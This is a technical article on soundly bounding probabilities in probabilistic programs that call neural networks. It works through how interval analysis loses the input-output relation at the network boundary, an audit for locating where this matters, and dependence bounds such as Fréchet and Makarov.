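# Keeping a neural network's output tied to its input when verifying a probabilistic program

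## What a program loses when it stores a network's output as a range

A probabilistic program is an ordinary program that can also draw random values from stated distributions. *Quantitative Analysis of Assertion Violations in Probabilistic Programs* (2020) gives essentially this definition and mentions machine learning, robotics and network analysis among the fields that use such programs. Because its variables depend on random draws, a probabilistic program defines a probability distribution over results instead of a single result. The natural questions about it therefore concern probabilities, such as how often a simulated vehicle leaves its lane.

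Some of these programs draw values, pass some of them to a neural network, and continue computing with its output. The network boundary is the point where that output returns to the program as an ordinary variable. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) study a similar arrangement in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*. In their driving example, two networks read the same dashcam image. One detects red lights and cars in front, and the other chooses between accelerating and braking. Arithmetic then combines the outputs into the probability that the car obeys the rule that it must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. The image varies within a small neighbourhood and the program makes no random draws, but the boundary is the same. They call the verification of such hybrids "largely under-explored".

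The question matters for guaranteed-safe AI, a family of proposals defined in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). In these proposals, a verifier checks an AI system against a mathematical model of the world. The model may be a probabilistic program, possibly written by a language model, and the guarantee may be a sound upper bound on the probability of violating a safety specification. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme with the same ambition, Ammann wants the programme's modelling languages to cover systems that mix random environments with neural components.

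### Sound bounds on a probability

The easy way to estimate a probability is to run the program many times and count, but this can mislead when the program also conditions on observed data. Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022), in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, give the example of a pedestrian who starts at an unknown distance from home, at most 3 km, and walks random steps of up to 1 km in either direction until arriving. A step counter shows a total of 1.1 km, and the program must infer where the walk started. Two standard sampling algorithms returned clearly different histograms, and nothing in either output showed which one to trust. Beutner and colleagues then computed bounds that the true distribution provably satisfies, and only one of the histograms violated them.

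A sound bound is a bound that no real execution ever violates, however loose it is. For a probability, the construction goes like this. Cut the space of random draws into pieces. For each piece, compute a set that contains every result the program can return for draws in that piece. Then:

- lower bound = total probability of the pieces whose result set lies wholly inside the event
- upper bound = total probability of the pieces whose result set overlaps the event at all

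So the lower bound collects the mass that surely satisfies the event, and the upper bound collects the mass that possibly does. Beutner and colleagues prove both sound under one condition each. For the lower bound the pieces must not overlap, or some mass would count twice. For the upper bound they must cover almost all possible draws, since a gap could hide mass that belongs to the event. (Conditioning on data adds a weight to every run, and the formulas then multiply each piece by its smallest or largest possible weight. The example below has no observations, so every weight is 1.)

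If x is uniform on [-1, 1] and the interval is split into four pieces of equal width, each piece has probability 0.25. For the event x > 0.25, the piece [0.5, 1] lies inside the event, [0, 0.5] straddles its edge, and the other two lie outside it. The bounds on the event's probability are therefore 0.25 and 0.5, and the true value is 0.375. The gap of 0.25 between the bounds is the undecided mass, which is the probability of the inputs for which the verifier cannot prove whether the event happens.

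Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, compute a guaranteed range of this kind for a network on its own by finding regions of the input space where the output is safe and regions where it is unsafe. The event they consider depends only on the network's output. When a program calls a network, an event can depend on both the output and the input, and questions about such events are much harder to answer from the result sets.

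### Abstract domains and interval arithmetic

A piece of the input contains infinitely many draws, so the verifier cannot find the set of results by running the program on each one. It needs an abstract domain, which is a finite way of describing a set of possible program states, with rules for updating the description at each operation. The general theory, abstract interpretation, dates from the 1970s. *AI2*, by Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, applied it to networks with tens of thousands of units. A rule is sound if the description it produces covers every state that a real run could reach from the states it was given. The description may also cover unreachable states, and usually does.

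The simplest useful choice is the interval domain, which keeps one lower and one upper number per variable and nothing about how variables relate. Its rules are interval arithmetic, a technique older than computer science. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, sets them out for the operations that networks use:

- addition: [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- subtraction: [a, b] - [c, d] = [a - d, b - c]
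- multiplication by a constant: scale both ends, and swap them if the constant is negative
- an increasing function g: apply it to the two ends, giving [g(a), g(b)]

Adding ranges is sound because if x lies between a and b, and z lies between c and d, then x + z lies between a + c and b + d. Applying one sound rule after another gives a sound rule for the whole chain, so new networks don't need special rules. Computing the output range takes little more computation than running the network twice, once for the lower ends and once for the upper.

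Storing variables as separate ranges loses precision when their values are related. Gehr and colleagues give an example with four possible states (x₁, x₂): (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The program computes 2x₁ - x₂, and the task is to show that the result never falls below -2. The results on the four states are -1, 1, -1 and 2, so the property holds. The interval domain stores x₁ in [0, 2] and x₂ in [1, 3], which puts 2x₁ - x₂ in [-3, 3]. The value -3 comes from the pair (0, 3), which the ranges allow but which is not one of the four states, so the verifier cannot prove the property even though it is true.

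The simplest example has only one variable. Suppose x lies in [0, 1] and a program computes x - x. The answer is always 0, but the subtraction rule receives [0, 1] twice and returns [0 - 1, 1 - 0] = [-1, 1]. That range would be exactly right if the operands were separate variables, each free in [0, 1], but they are the same variable, and the ranges don't record this. This is called the dependency problem. Albarghouthi gives the same example as a network, with one unit that negates x and another that adds the result back to x, and attributes the failure to the domain being non-relational. A relational domain also records constraints linking several variables. Zonotopes, symbolic intervals and DeepPoly, which come later, are three ways to do this.

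### The running example

Here is a program with a network call, small enough to check by hand.

```
x = uniform(-1, 1)
y = relu(x) - 0.5 * relu(-x)     # the network
d = y - x
```

We can read x as a vehicle's true sideways offset, y as a network's estimate of that offset, and d as the estimate's error. The verifier must bound P(d > 0.6) and P(d > 0.25).

The network f has two hidden units, both rectified linear units (ReLUs), the most common kind. A ReLU computes ReLU(v) = max(0, v). If the whole range of v lies above 0, the unit returns v, and if the whole range lies below 0, it returns 0. In both cases the unit is linear on that range and easy to handle. A ReLU is unstable if its input can be negative or positive within the region considered. Both units here are unstable on x in [-1, 1] because their inputs, x and -x, each cross 0.

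For x ≥ 0, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x and d = 0. For x < 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs -x, so y = 0.5x and d = -0.5x. Over the interval [-1, 1], y therefore ranges over [-0.5, 1] and d over [0, 0.5], so the true value of P(d > 0.6) is 0. The event d > 0.25 requires x < -0.5, which covers a quarter of the interval, so the true value of P(d > 0.25) is 0.25.

Now the verifier uses the interval domain, with the whole input range as a single piece. Both x and -x lie in [-1, 1], so both ReLU outputs lie in [0, 1]. Then y lies in [0, 1] - 0.5·[0, 1] = [-0.5, 1], which is exactly the true range. The subtraction d = y - x gives [-0.5 - 1, 1 - (-1)] = [-1.5, 2], which is seven times as wide as the true range of d. This interval overlaps both events but lies inside neither, so the verifier reports a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 for each.

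| Quantity | True answer | Interval domain, one piece |
| --- | --- | --- |
| y | [-0.5, 1] | [-0.5, 1] |
| d = y - x | [0, 0.5] | [-1.5, 2] |
| P(d > 0.6) | 0 | between 0 and 1 |
| P(d > 0.25) | 0.25 | between 0 and 1 |

Both probability bounds are sound and both are worthless, as every probability lies between 0 and 1.

### Where the error comes from

The whole error arises at the network boundary, when the verifier stores y as a range of its own. The true pairs (x, y) form a bent line, but the program state after the call is the full rectangle around that line. The top value of y - x, 2, needs x = -1 and y = 1, but f(-1) = -0.5. The bottom value, -1.5, needs x = 1 and y = -0.5, but f(1) = 1. The network analysis gives the exact range for y. Intervals did lose the fact that the two ReLU outputs are never positive together, but here the extreme values of y don't depend on it. The subtraction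 rule is also exact, since every number in [-1.5, 2] is y - x for some x in [-1, 1] and some y in [-0.5, 1].

The interval domain loses precision even when no ReLU is unstable. When x is in [0, 1], both units are linear and y = x exactly, so d is always 0. The interval domain still gives d in [0, 1] - [0, 1] = [-1, 1], as in the x - x example.

Even a verifier that returned the tightest possible range for any network would therefore change nothing in this program. The driving system of Manginas and colleagues has the same weakness. One of their baselines bounds the networks with intervals and then solves the arithmetic part exactly. They point out that the extremes over a box of ranges lie at its corners, where each output takes its lowest or highest value. Suppose the red-light probability lies in [0.3, 0.4] and the braking probability in [0.6, 0.9]. One corner pairs a red-light probability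 of 0.4 with a braking probability of 0.6. The solver has to consider that corner even if no single image produces both values, so solving the arithmetic exactly doesn't remove impossible combinations. Their own method joins the networks and the arithmetic into one graph and bounds the final output directly. The joined graph makes it possible to keep the relation between the two networks' outputs, but only if the verifier uses a relational domain. In their scaling experiment they use interval bound propagation, which passes plain ranges through the graph and loses this relation.

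An older example shows that keeping the link to the input can matter more than enclosing the values tightly. In *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions*, Goubault and Putot (2009) analyse a program that is nearly the running example. A function returns x + 1 for x ≥ 0 and x - 1 otherwise, and the main program subtracts x from the function's output, for x in [-1, 1]. The result is always 1 or -1. Plain intervals put the output in [-2, 2] and the difference in [-3, 3]. Goubault and Putot also compare two descriptions of the function's input-output pairs. The tighter one uses new symbols that are not tied to the caller's x, so the computed range for the difference is again [-3, 3]. The looser one describes the output as the caller's x plus something in [-1, 1], so the computed range is [-1, 1].

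Cutting the input into smaller pieces shrinks the intervals. With the four pieces from before, the bounds for y > 0.25 are 0.25 and 0.5, the same as for x > 0.25. The bounds for d > 0.6 improve to 0 and 0.25. But the bounds for d > 0.25 are still 0 and 1, because on each piece the interval for d extends both above and below 0.25.

For some events, the bounds stay loose however finely the input range is cut. Beutner and colleagues illustrate this with a program that draws s and branches on whether s - s is at most 0. It always takes the same branch, yet on any piece [a, b] of positive width the interval for s - s is [a - b, b - a], which contains both positive and negative values. Their theorem that finer pieces bring the bounds arbitrarily close to the truth therefore covers only programs that use a sampled value at most once in each branch condition and at most once in the value they return.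 They report that most examples they found in the literature comply. The expression f(x) - x does not, because it uses x twice even if the network counts as a single operation. In the running example, the true value of P(d > 0) is 0.5. On every piece [a, b] with a ≥ 0 the network returns y = x, but the interval for d is again [a - b, b - a], so the verifier has to count the piece as possibly inside the event. Half the probability stays undecided and the upper bound stays at 1, however fine the pieces are.

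## Finding the places where the lost relation matters

Interval analysis can stay exact even when a program reuses a random draw after the network call. In the running example, y + x and y - x both reuse x, yet intervals give the exact range of y + x. It therefore makes sense to find the operations that need a relational domain before using the extra computation it requires.

### Marking the suspect operations

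The audit starts with the program's data-flow graph, which has a node for every draw, call and operation, and an arrow from each value to the operations that use it. The network call counts as a single node. The audit can drop nodes that don't lead to the event in question, since precision there doesn't affect the answer.

The next step is to label every node with the random draws it depends on. A draw is labeled with its own name, and every other node gets all the labels of its operands. An operation is suspect if two of its operands share a label. In the running example, x and y both have the label x, so the subtraction d = y - x is suspect. If the program also drew sensor noise e and computed y + e, the operands would have the labels x and e, so the addition would not be suspect.

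An operation that passes the check loses nothing. Its operands' labels don't overlap, so every value of one operand can occur with every value of the other, and the rectangle that the interval domain stores is exactly the set of possible pairs. *The Fundamental Theorems of Interval Analysis* contains the general result that interval evaluation gives exactly the set of values an expression can take if each variable occurs only once in it. This requires the operands' own ranges to be exact, which for y depends on the network analysis.

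Arithmetic doesn't carry all of the dependence, so the labels need some care:

- If the program sets z to 1 when x > 0 and to 0 otherwise, z depends on x although no formula for z contains x. Variables set inside a branch therefore also take the labels of its guard, the condition of the branch.
- A draw whose distribution has x as a parameter takes x's label.
- If the program observes a value computed from two draws, the observation ties them together, and each should take the other's label.

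Labels can also overstate dependence, since a network's output may not depend on one of its inputs. This error only wastes time, by passing a harmless operation on to the next test.

### Harmless and harmful reuse

The upper end of an interval sum is the sum of the operands' largest values. It is exact if a single draw produces both of those values, and the lower end is exact if a single draw produces both smallest values. In y + x, the draw x = 1 gives y = 1 and x = -1 gives y = -0.5, so [-0.5, 1] + [-1, 1] = [-1.5, 2] is the true range.

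For y - x, the ends would need x and y at opposite extremes, and no draw produces that because y rises with x.

For sums and differences, whether the lost relation matters therefore depends on whether each operand rises or falls with the shared draw. If both rise, it matters for their difference but not their sum, and the reverse holds if one rises while the other falls. This test is inconclusive if an operand rises and then falls.

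Interval bounds on the slope can often prove whether an output rises or falls with its input. A ReLU's slope is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on, so an unstable unit has a slope somewhere in [0, 1]. If the two units in the running example have slopes s₁ and s₂, the slope of y with respect to x is s₁ + 0.5·s₂, which lies in [0, 1.5]. So y never falls as x grows, and losing the relation between them is provably harmless in y + x.

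For d, the same calculation gives a slope of s₁ + 0.5·s₂ - 1, which lies in [-1, 0.5], so it doesn't show whether d rises or falls with x. In fact, d never rises with x. If a verifier could establish this, it could get the exact range, [0, 0.5], by evaluating d at x = -1 and x = 1, since *Using Gradual Numbers to Analyze Non-Monotonic Functions of Fuzzy Intervals* (2007) gives the rule that a continuous function monotone in each argument takes its extreme values at the ends of the intervals. The slope calculation can't establish it because the dependency problem also affects slopes. The calculation lets s₁ and s₂ vary separately, although one unit is on exactly when the other is off.

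Araya, Neveu and Trombettoni (2011), in *An Interval Extension Based on Occurrence Grouping*, handle functions that are not monotone in a variable by sorting the variable's occurrences into those along which the function rises and those along which it falls. The expression y + x rises along both occurrences of x, the one inside y and the one added to it. The expression y - x rises along the first and falls along the second, so plain interval arithmetic evaluates them at opposite ends of x's range.

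Products and guards also need attention. In a product, the effect of one operand depends on the sign of the other, so the direction in which the operands move isn't enough to tell whether the lost relation matters. Interval arithmetic puts y·x in [-1, 1], but the true range is [0, 1] because y and x always have the same sign. A guard such as y > x tests the sign of y - x, so it can be treated as a subtraction.

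A harmless operation also doesn't restore the relation for later ones. Suppose the program stores s = y + x and later computes s - 2x. The range of s is exact, but s is now a separate variable with its own range, so the next step gives [-1.5, 2] - [-2, 2] = [-3.5, 4] for a quantity that equals y - x. The audit therefore has to check every suspect operation leading to the event.

### Comparing certified and sampled ranges

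The direction test doesn't show how much precision an operation loses. That can be estimated by running the program many times, recording the smallest and largest value at each suspect node, and comparing them with the certified range. *A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision* (2026) notes, in its account of the dependency problem, that the true range always lies inside the computed interval. The sampled range lies inside the true one, so the gap between the sampled and certified ranges is the most that any better method could tighten the range at that node.

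A thousand runs of the running example will typically produce values of d from 0 to about 0.499. The certified range has width 3.5 and the sampled range has width 0.5. Here are the nodes discussed so far, with the limits that the samples approach:

| Expression | Certified by intervals | Sampled, in the limit | Widths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y | [-0.5, 1] | [-0.5, 1] | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| y + x | [-1.5, 2] | [-1.5, 2] | 3.5 and 3.5 |
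| y·x | [-1, 1] | [0, 1] | 2 and 1 |
| y - x | [-1.5, 2] | [0, 0.5] | 3.5 and 0.5 |
| (y + x) - 2x | [-3.5, 4] | [0, 0.5] | 7.5 and 0.5 |

It helps to go through the nodes in program order, because losing the relation at one node widens the bounds on everything computed from it. The first node where the gap appears is the one to repair, which in the running example is the subtraction.

If the two ranges nearly agree, the node needs no further work. A large gap is less conclusive, because sampling can miss rare values. If the network's output spiked over a stretch of x only 0.001 wide, a thousand uniform draws from [-1, 1] would miss the spike about 60% of the time. It therefore makes sense to search for extreme values with an optimiser as well before concluding that the verifier's range is too wide.

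For the lost relation to matter to the answer, the event's threshold also has to fall between the true upper end of d's range, 0.5, and the certified one, 2. This is the case for P(d > 0.6). Intervals already prove that P(d > 2.5) = 0, since 2.5 is above the certified range.

### Repairs that leave the gap open

Algebra can sometimes remove the repeated x. Every number x equals relu(x) - relu(-x), and putting this into d = y - x gives d = 0.5·relu(-x). Now x occurs once, and interval arithmetic gives [0, 0.5]. The example's weights are simple enough to cancel by hand, but a trained network's rarely are. Even some short formulas can't be rewritten this way. *Using Gradual Numbers* gives x·eˣ as an expression that nobody can write with a single x.

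Intervals already give the exact range of y, so an exact verifier for the network helps only if the question also involves x. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) defines a language for such questions. An assertion has a condition on the inputs, one or more network calls, and a condition that may involve both inputs and outputs. In the paper's driving example, one network chooses a steering command from a camera image, and a second recognises stop signs in the same image. The property is that whenever the second network outputs "yes", the first outputs "decelerate". The prototype builds on Marabou, a constraint solver for networks, which searches for an input that violates the property. If there is none, the property holds.

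For the running example, the assertion would be that x in [-1, 1] implies f(x) - x ≤ 0.6. An exact solver finds no violation, so P(d > 0.6) = 0. But the solver's formula has to include all the arithmetic between the call and the event, and exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so the running time can grow very quickly with the size of the network. A single query also gives only a yes or no. For P(d > 0.25), the solver would find a violation, such as x = -0.9, and the verifier would still have to work out the probability of a violation.

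Training the network to give narrow output ranges under interval bound propagation, the basis of most work on provably robust classifiers, does not solve the problem either. The width of an interval difference is the sum of the two widths, and x has width 2, so no network can give d a certified range narrower than 2. A perfect estimator with y = x would have no error but a certified range of [-2, 2], which is wider than the present one. A useless network that always returned 0 would get [-1, 1], so training against the certified width of d would push the network towards that answer.

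There are also proven limits on what such training can achieve for the network itself. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider three points on a line, -2, 0 and 2, with labels -1, +1 and -1. A network classifies a point by the sign of its output. The demand is that interval analysis should prove the right sign on every neighbourhood of each point with radius below 1, which is half the distance between neighbouring points. No ReLU network of any shape satisfies it. The argument is short:

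1. The output must be negative just to the left of -1 and positive just to the right, so by continuity f(-1) = 0. In the same way f(1) = 0.
2. Their main theorem covers any ReLU network that takes the same value at two different inputs. Some interval strictly between those inputs then has a computed output range that contains the shared value.
3. So there is an interval [a, b] strictly inside (-1, 1) whose computed range contains 0. But this interval lies in a neighbourhood of the point 0, where the computed range should be wholly positive.

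Networks with one hidden layer do worse. Mirman and colleagues consider points on a line, spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, and neighbourhoods of radius α ≤ 1 around them. They prove that interval analysis can't certify any one-hidden-layer network on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more such points, so for α = 0.5 nine points are already too many. Yet for any set of labelled points on a line, they construct a one-hidden-layer network that classifies every neighbourhood correctly. A correct network therefore exists for those nine points, but interval analysis can't prove it correct.

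These theorems are about worst cases. The three-point result requires certificates out to the midpoints, and earlier universal-approximation theorems suggest that deeper networks can succeed if the specification stops a little short of them. Still, the theorems are a reason to test the network's own node in the audit, particularly when its output rises and then falls. The definitions are also useful for the program. For the step that copies x into (x, x), Mirman and colleagues write the interval rule as B × B, which turns a range B into a rectangle of independent pairs. The running program makes the same kind of copy when it sends one x into the network and keeps the other for the subtraction.

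### How a working analyser drops the relation

In *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*, Christakis, Eniser and colleagues connect a program analyser to a separate network analyser. When the program analyser reaches a call o := nn(i₁, …, iₙ), it applies the following rule to its current description of the program state. The running example on the right uses intervals as the program's domain.

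| Step | What the rule does | Running example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Project | keep only what the state records about the network's inputs | x in [-1, 1] |
| 2. Convert | translate that into the network analyser's domain | x in [-1, 1], in the new format |
| 3. Analyse | run the network analysis on it | a description of y, possibly in terms of x |
| 4. Forget | in the original state, delete the old value of o | nothing to delete |
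| 5. Convert back and conjoin | translate the result into the program's domain and add it to the state | x in [-1, 1] and y in [-0.5, 1] |

The relation between x and y is lost in the conversion back to the program's domain. The network analyser may capture a good deal about how y depends on x in step 3, but if the program's domain can hold only ranges, the conversion discards all of it. Projection does little damage, because step 5 adds the result to the original state, which still contains everything it held about the other variables.

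Christakis and colleagues warn that conversion can cause a "fatal loss of precision", and their example involves only the output. Suppose a network chooses a vehicle's next move, coded as a number from 0 to 7, and the analysis finds that only moves 1 and 7 are possible. A domain with one interval per variable must store this as [1, 7], which includes five moves the network never chooses. If one of them leads into a wall, the proof fails. They therefore used Boxes, a domain that stores Boolean combinations of intervals and can represent 1 and 7 separately. Boxes can also store a crude relation between input and output, with one box for "position on the left, move 1" and another for "position on the right, move 7". This requires running the network analysis on each region separately and keeping each result paired with its region.

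### The Racetrack results

Christakis and colleagues tested the method on Racetrack, a benchmark in which a vehicle must cross a grid to a goal without hitting obstacles. The controller is about 400 lines of C. At each step it calls a four-layer network with 14 inputs, 9 outputs and 64 units per hidden layer, which picks an acceleration. A run lasts at most 50 steps. The 26 variants differ in the map, how well the network was trained, the noise, and whether the controller simulates a few moves ahead before acting. Crab analysed the program, and either DeepSymbol or Eran analysed the network. Each analysis covered one start cell.

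Crab alone, which has to assume that the network might return anything, proved nothing for any start cell. Replacing Boxes with Polyhedra, a domain that records linear constraints between program variables, made no difference because Crab still had no information about the network to relate to other variables. With the network analysis connected, the tool proved for the vast majority of start cells that the vehicle reaches the goal without crashing when the controller switched off the random loss of acceleration within three cells of an obstacle. It proved this for fewer cells when the noise continued closer to obstacles.

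The tool generally produced fewer proofs for networks with less training. On one map, however, it proved crash avoidance more often for a poorly trained network than for a moderately trained one. Christakis and colleagues suspect that the training penalty was higher for crashing than for getting stuck, so a poorly trained network learned mainly to avoid crashing. Simulating three moves ahead raised the average analysis time per start cell on the small map from about 28 minutes to 1 hour 47 minutes. The tool remained precise overall, although it failed to verify a few cells with three moves of lookahead that it had verified with one.

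The choice of network analyser made less difference. The table gives the number of start cells from which the tool proved that the vehicle reaches the goal. "Noisy network" means that the vehicle may take any acceleration to which the network might give a confidence above 0.25.

| Map | DeepSymbol | Eran | DeepSymbol, noisy network | Eran, noisy network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small (12 × 35) | 216 | 214 | 170 | 181 |
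| Big (30 × 33) | 455 | 459 | 109 | 131 |
| Ring (45 × 50) | 499 | 485 | 195 | 203 |

The study supports connecting the two analyses, but it gives little evidence about programs like the running example. The controller reuses the network's input, because it moves the vehicle from its current position by an acceleration that depends on that position, and the audit would mark this step. But the program state consists of integers, the network's output becomes one of a few discrete actions, and each analysis starts from a single cell. At the first step there is only one position, so pairing it with a set of actions loses nothing. It is unclear how much the tool loses later, when noise has spread the vehicle over many positions, because no experiment compared it with a version that kept position and action linked. No variant subtracts a real-valued input from a real-valued output.

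The analysis also gives yes-or-no guarantees rather than probabilities. It treats loss of acceleration as possible at each step and accepts a start cell only if the vehicle reaches the goal in every case. It therefore rejects a start cell from which the vehicle crashes once in a million runs, just as it rejects one from which the vehicle always crashes.

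## Bounding probabilities when the dependence between input and output is unknown

A verifier needs probabilities to distinguish a one-in-a-million crash from a certain one, and ranges alone give it very little information about them. Suppose it also stores the marginals, which are the full distributions of x and y taken separately. The verifier still lacks the joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of x and y values.

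In the running example, the marginals are easy to write as cumulative distribution functions (CDFs). A CDF gives the probability that a variable is at most t:

- for x: F(t) = (t + 1)/2 on [-1, 1]
- for y: G(t) = t + 0.5 on [-0.5, 0], and G(t) = 0.5 + 0.5t on [0, 1]

Like x, y is negative half of the time, but the network squeezes the negative half into an interval of length 0.5.

### Assuming independence

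Because y = x whenever x is positive, the events x > 0.9 and y > 0.9 always coincide. Each has probability 0.05, so the probability of both is also 0.05. The easiest way to get a joint distribution is to assume that x and y are independent and multiply, but here that gives 0.0025, one twentieth of the true value.

For the error d = y - x, the independence assumption errs in the other direction. If x were independent of y, P(d > 0.6) would be the average over y of P(x < y - 0.6), which is (y + 0.4)/2 when y is above -0.4 and 0 otherwise. This average is 0.265, with 0.04 from negative values of y and 0.225 from positive values, but the true probability is 0. The probability computed under independence is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound in general, and a verifier can't tell from the marginals which way it errs.

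*Towards Puffin* (Gray, De Angelis and Ferson, 2021) gives an example where wrongly assuming independence understates a risk. Five quantities lie between 0 and 1, and something bad happens if their sum reaches 4.5. A million simulated runs with independent uniform values put the probability at about 0.00025. If the five quantities were uniform but always equal to each other, it would be 0.1, about 400 times higher. The paper also cites the Fukushima nuclear accident, where the backup generators stood close together and a single flood defeated the redundancy the engineers had planned.

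The verifier can multiply the probabilities of two operands if their dependence labels from the audit don't overlap, because separate draws in a probabilistic program are independent by definition. In the subtraction y - x, both operands have the label x, so the labels don't justify multiplying there.

### Bounds for every possible dependence

The Fréchet bounds limit the probability that two events happen together, whatever the link between them:

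max(P(A) + P(B) - 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

The upper bound holds because two events can't happen together more often than either one happens. The lower bound holds because events whose probabilities add up to more than 1 must overlap by at least the excess. For x > 0.9 and y > 0.9, the bounds are 0 and 0.05, and the true probability equals the upper bound.

*Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (Zhang and Richardson, 2024) gives the same bounds for whole distributions. By Sklar's theorem, every joint CDF equals C(F(s), G(t)), where F and G are the marginal CDFs and C is a function on the unit square called a copula. The copula describes all the dependence between the two variables. Independence corresponds to C(a, b) = a·b. Every copula lies between W(a, b) = max(a + b - 1, 0) and M(a, b) = min(a, b). The running example has the copula M, because y rises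 strictly with x.

Kolmogorov asked what the marginals of two variables imply about the distribution of their sum. Makarov and Rüschendorf independently answered this in 1982, and their result also covers differences because y - x is the sum of y and -x. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) applies the result for differences to medicine, where a trial shows how treated and untreated patients fare but never both outcomes for the same patient.

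The argument needs only the Fréchet bounds. Choose any number t. If y ≤ t and x ≥ t - δ, then y - x ≤ δ. The two conditions hold together with probability at least G(t) - F(t - δ), so d ≤ δ has at least that probability. In the same way, x < t - δ and y > t together force d > δ. Since t is arbitrary, the verifier can pick the best one for each bound:

- P(d > δ) ≤ 1 - max over t of [G(t) - F(t - δ)]
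- P(d > δ) ≥ max over t of [F(t - δ) - G(t)]

For δ = 0.6, t = 0 gives the best upper bound. The probability that y ≤ 0 is 0.5 and the probability that x ≥ -0.6 is 0.8, so both hold with probability at least 0.3, and P(d > 0.6) is at most 0.7. The lower bound is 0. For δ = 0.25, t = 0 gives a probability of at least 0.5 + 0.625 - 1 = 0.125 that both y ≤ 0 and x ≥ -0.25, so the upper bound is 0.875. The lower bound is 0.125, because y never falls below -0.5 and d therefore exceeds 0.25 whenever x < -0.75.

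| Event | True probability | Assuming independence | Sound for any dependence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x > 0.9 and y > 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0 to 0.05 |
| d > 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.125 to 0.875 |
| d > 0.6 | 0 | 0.265 | 0 to 0.7 |

The bounds in the last column are narrower than the 0 to 1 that plain ranges gave for d, but still too wide to be useful, and no calculation from the marginals alone can tighten them. Suppose x and y are each ranked from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), and the x of rank u is paired with the y of rank u + 0.31, starting again from the bottom when the rank passes 1. Both marginals stay the same, but d is at least 0.62 in 69% of runs. A verifier that has only the marginals can't rule this pairing out. A shift closer to 0.3 brings P(d > 0.6) closer to 0.7, although no pairing reaches 0.7 exactly. Zhang and Richardson stress that a bound can be impossible to improve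 even if no joint distribution attains it.

They also show that a widely used formula for differences can be too loose when a variable takes a single value with positive probability. To bound P(v - u ≤ δ) from below, the formula compares P(v ≤ t) with P(u ≤ t - δ). If u and v are each 0 or 1 with probability 0.5, it gives a lower bound of 0 for P(v - u ≤ 0). But v exceeds u only when v = 1 and u = 0, which has probability at most 0.5, so the best lower bound is 0.5. Replacing P(u ≤ t - δ) with P(u < t - δ) gives this value. The correction matters for networks because a ReLU returns exactly 0 for every negative input, so its output can equal 0 with positive probability.

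### When the output provably rises with the input

Puffin, the tool that Gray and colleagues describe, rewrites a program so that it computes with uncertain quantities. It replaces each arithmetic operator with a function that takes the kind of dependence between the operands as an argument. The options include independence, perfect dependence (the highest values of one operand always go with the highest of the other), opposite dependence, and Fréchet, which makes no assumption. Gray and colleagues recommend Fréchet unless the analyst knows more about the dependence.

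In the running example, the dependence can be determined. The slope calculation in the audit proved that y never falls as x grows. Because there is only one draw, the dependence is perfect, and the marginals determine the joint distribution. At rank u, x equals 2u - 1, and y equals u - 0.5 for u up to 0.5 and 2u - 1 above that. The difference d = y - x is therefore 0.5 - u for the lower half of the ranks and 0 for the upper half. So P(d > 0.6) = 0 and P(d > 0.25) = 0.25, both exact. The slope calculation alone could not determine the range of d.

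This repair works only in limited cases. If y also depends on a second random draw, it can rise with x without having the same rank as x. A trained network's output also often rises over some inputs and falls over others. Finally, the calculation needs the exact marginal distribution of y, which a network analysis rarely provides.

### Probability boxes and masses on intervals

If the verifier knows a distribution only approximately, it can store a p-box, which is a lower and an upper CDF that enclose the true one. A Dempster-Shafer structure holds similar information in a form that makes arithmetic easier. It is a list of intervals, each with a probability mass, and the masses add up to 1. Each mass lies somewhere inside its interval, but the structure doesn't record where. To convert the structure to a p-box, the verifier sets the lower CDF at t to the total mass of the intervals that lie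 wholly at or below t, and the upper CDF at t to the total mass of the intervals that start at or below t.

With the four equal pieces of x from before, interval analysis of the network gives these structures:

| Mass | Interval for x | Interval for y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | [-1, -0.5] | [-0.5, -0.25] |
| 0.25 | [-0.5, 0] | [-0.25, 0] |
| 0.25 | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] |
| 0.25 | [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1] |

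The rows of this table still link x to y. A verifier that stores the two columns as separate structures loses that link.

To subtract the structures assuming independence, the verifier takes all 16 pairs of a y-interval and an x-interval, subtracts the x-interval from the y-interval, and multiplies their masses, so each pair gets mass 0.0625. Addition works the same way. Only one pair, y in [0.5, 1] with x in [-1, -0.5], has a difference wholly above 0.6, and seven have a difference at least partly above it. The bounds on P(d > 0.6) are therefore 0.0625 and 0.4375. The true value is 0, so the lower bound is false even though every interval operation was sound.

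Under unknown dependence, the verifier uses the same 16 pairs but treats their masses as unknowns. The masses must be non-negative, and those in each row and column must add up to the mass of the corresponding interval. A linear program finds the smallest and largest total mass the event can have. For d > 0.6, the bounds are 0 and 0.75. The maximum occurs when y in [0.5, 1] is paired with x in [0, 0.5], y in [0, 0.5] with x in [-0.5, 0], and y in [-0.25, 0] with x in [-1, -0.5]. These bounds are slightly wider than the 0 and 0.7 from the exact marginals because four pieces describe the marginals coarsely. For d > 0.25, the bounds are 0 and 1.

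*Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (2023) extends the Makarov bounds to marginals that may differ from a reference distribution by a limited Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much probability mass must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

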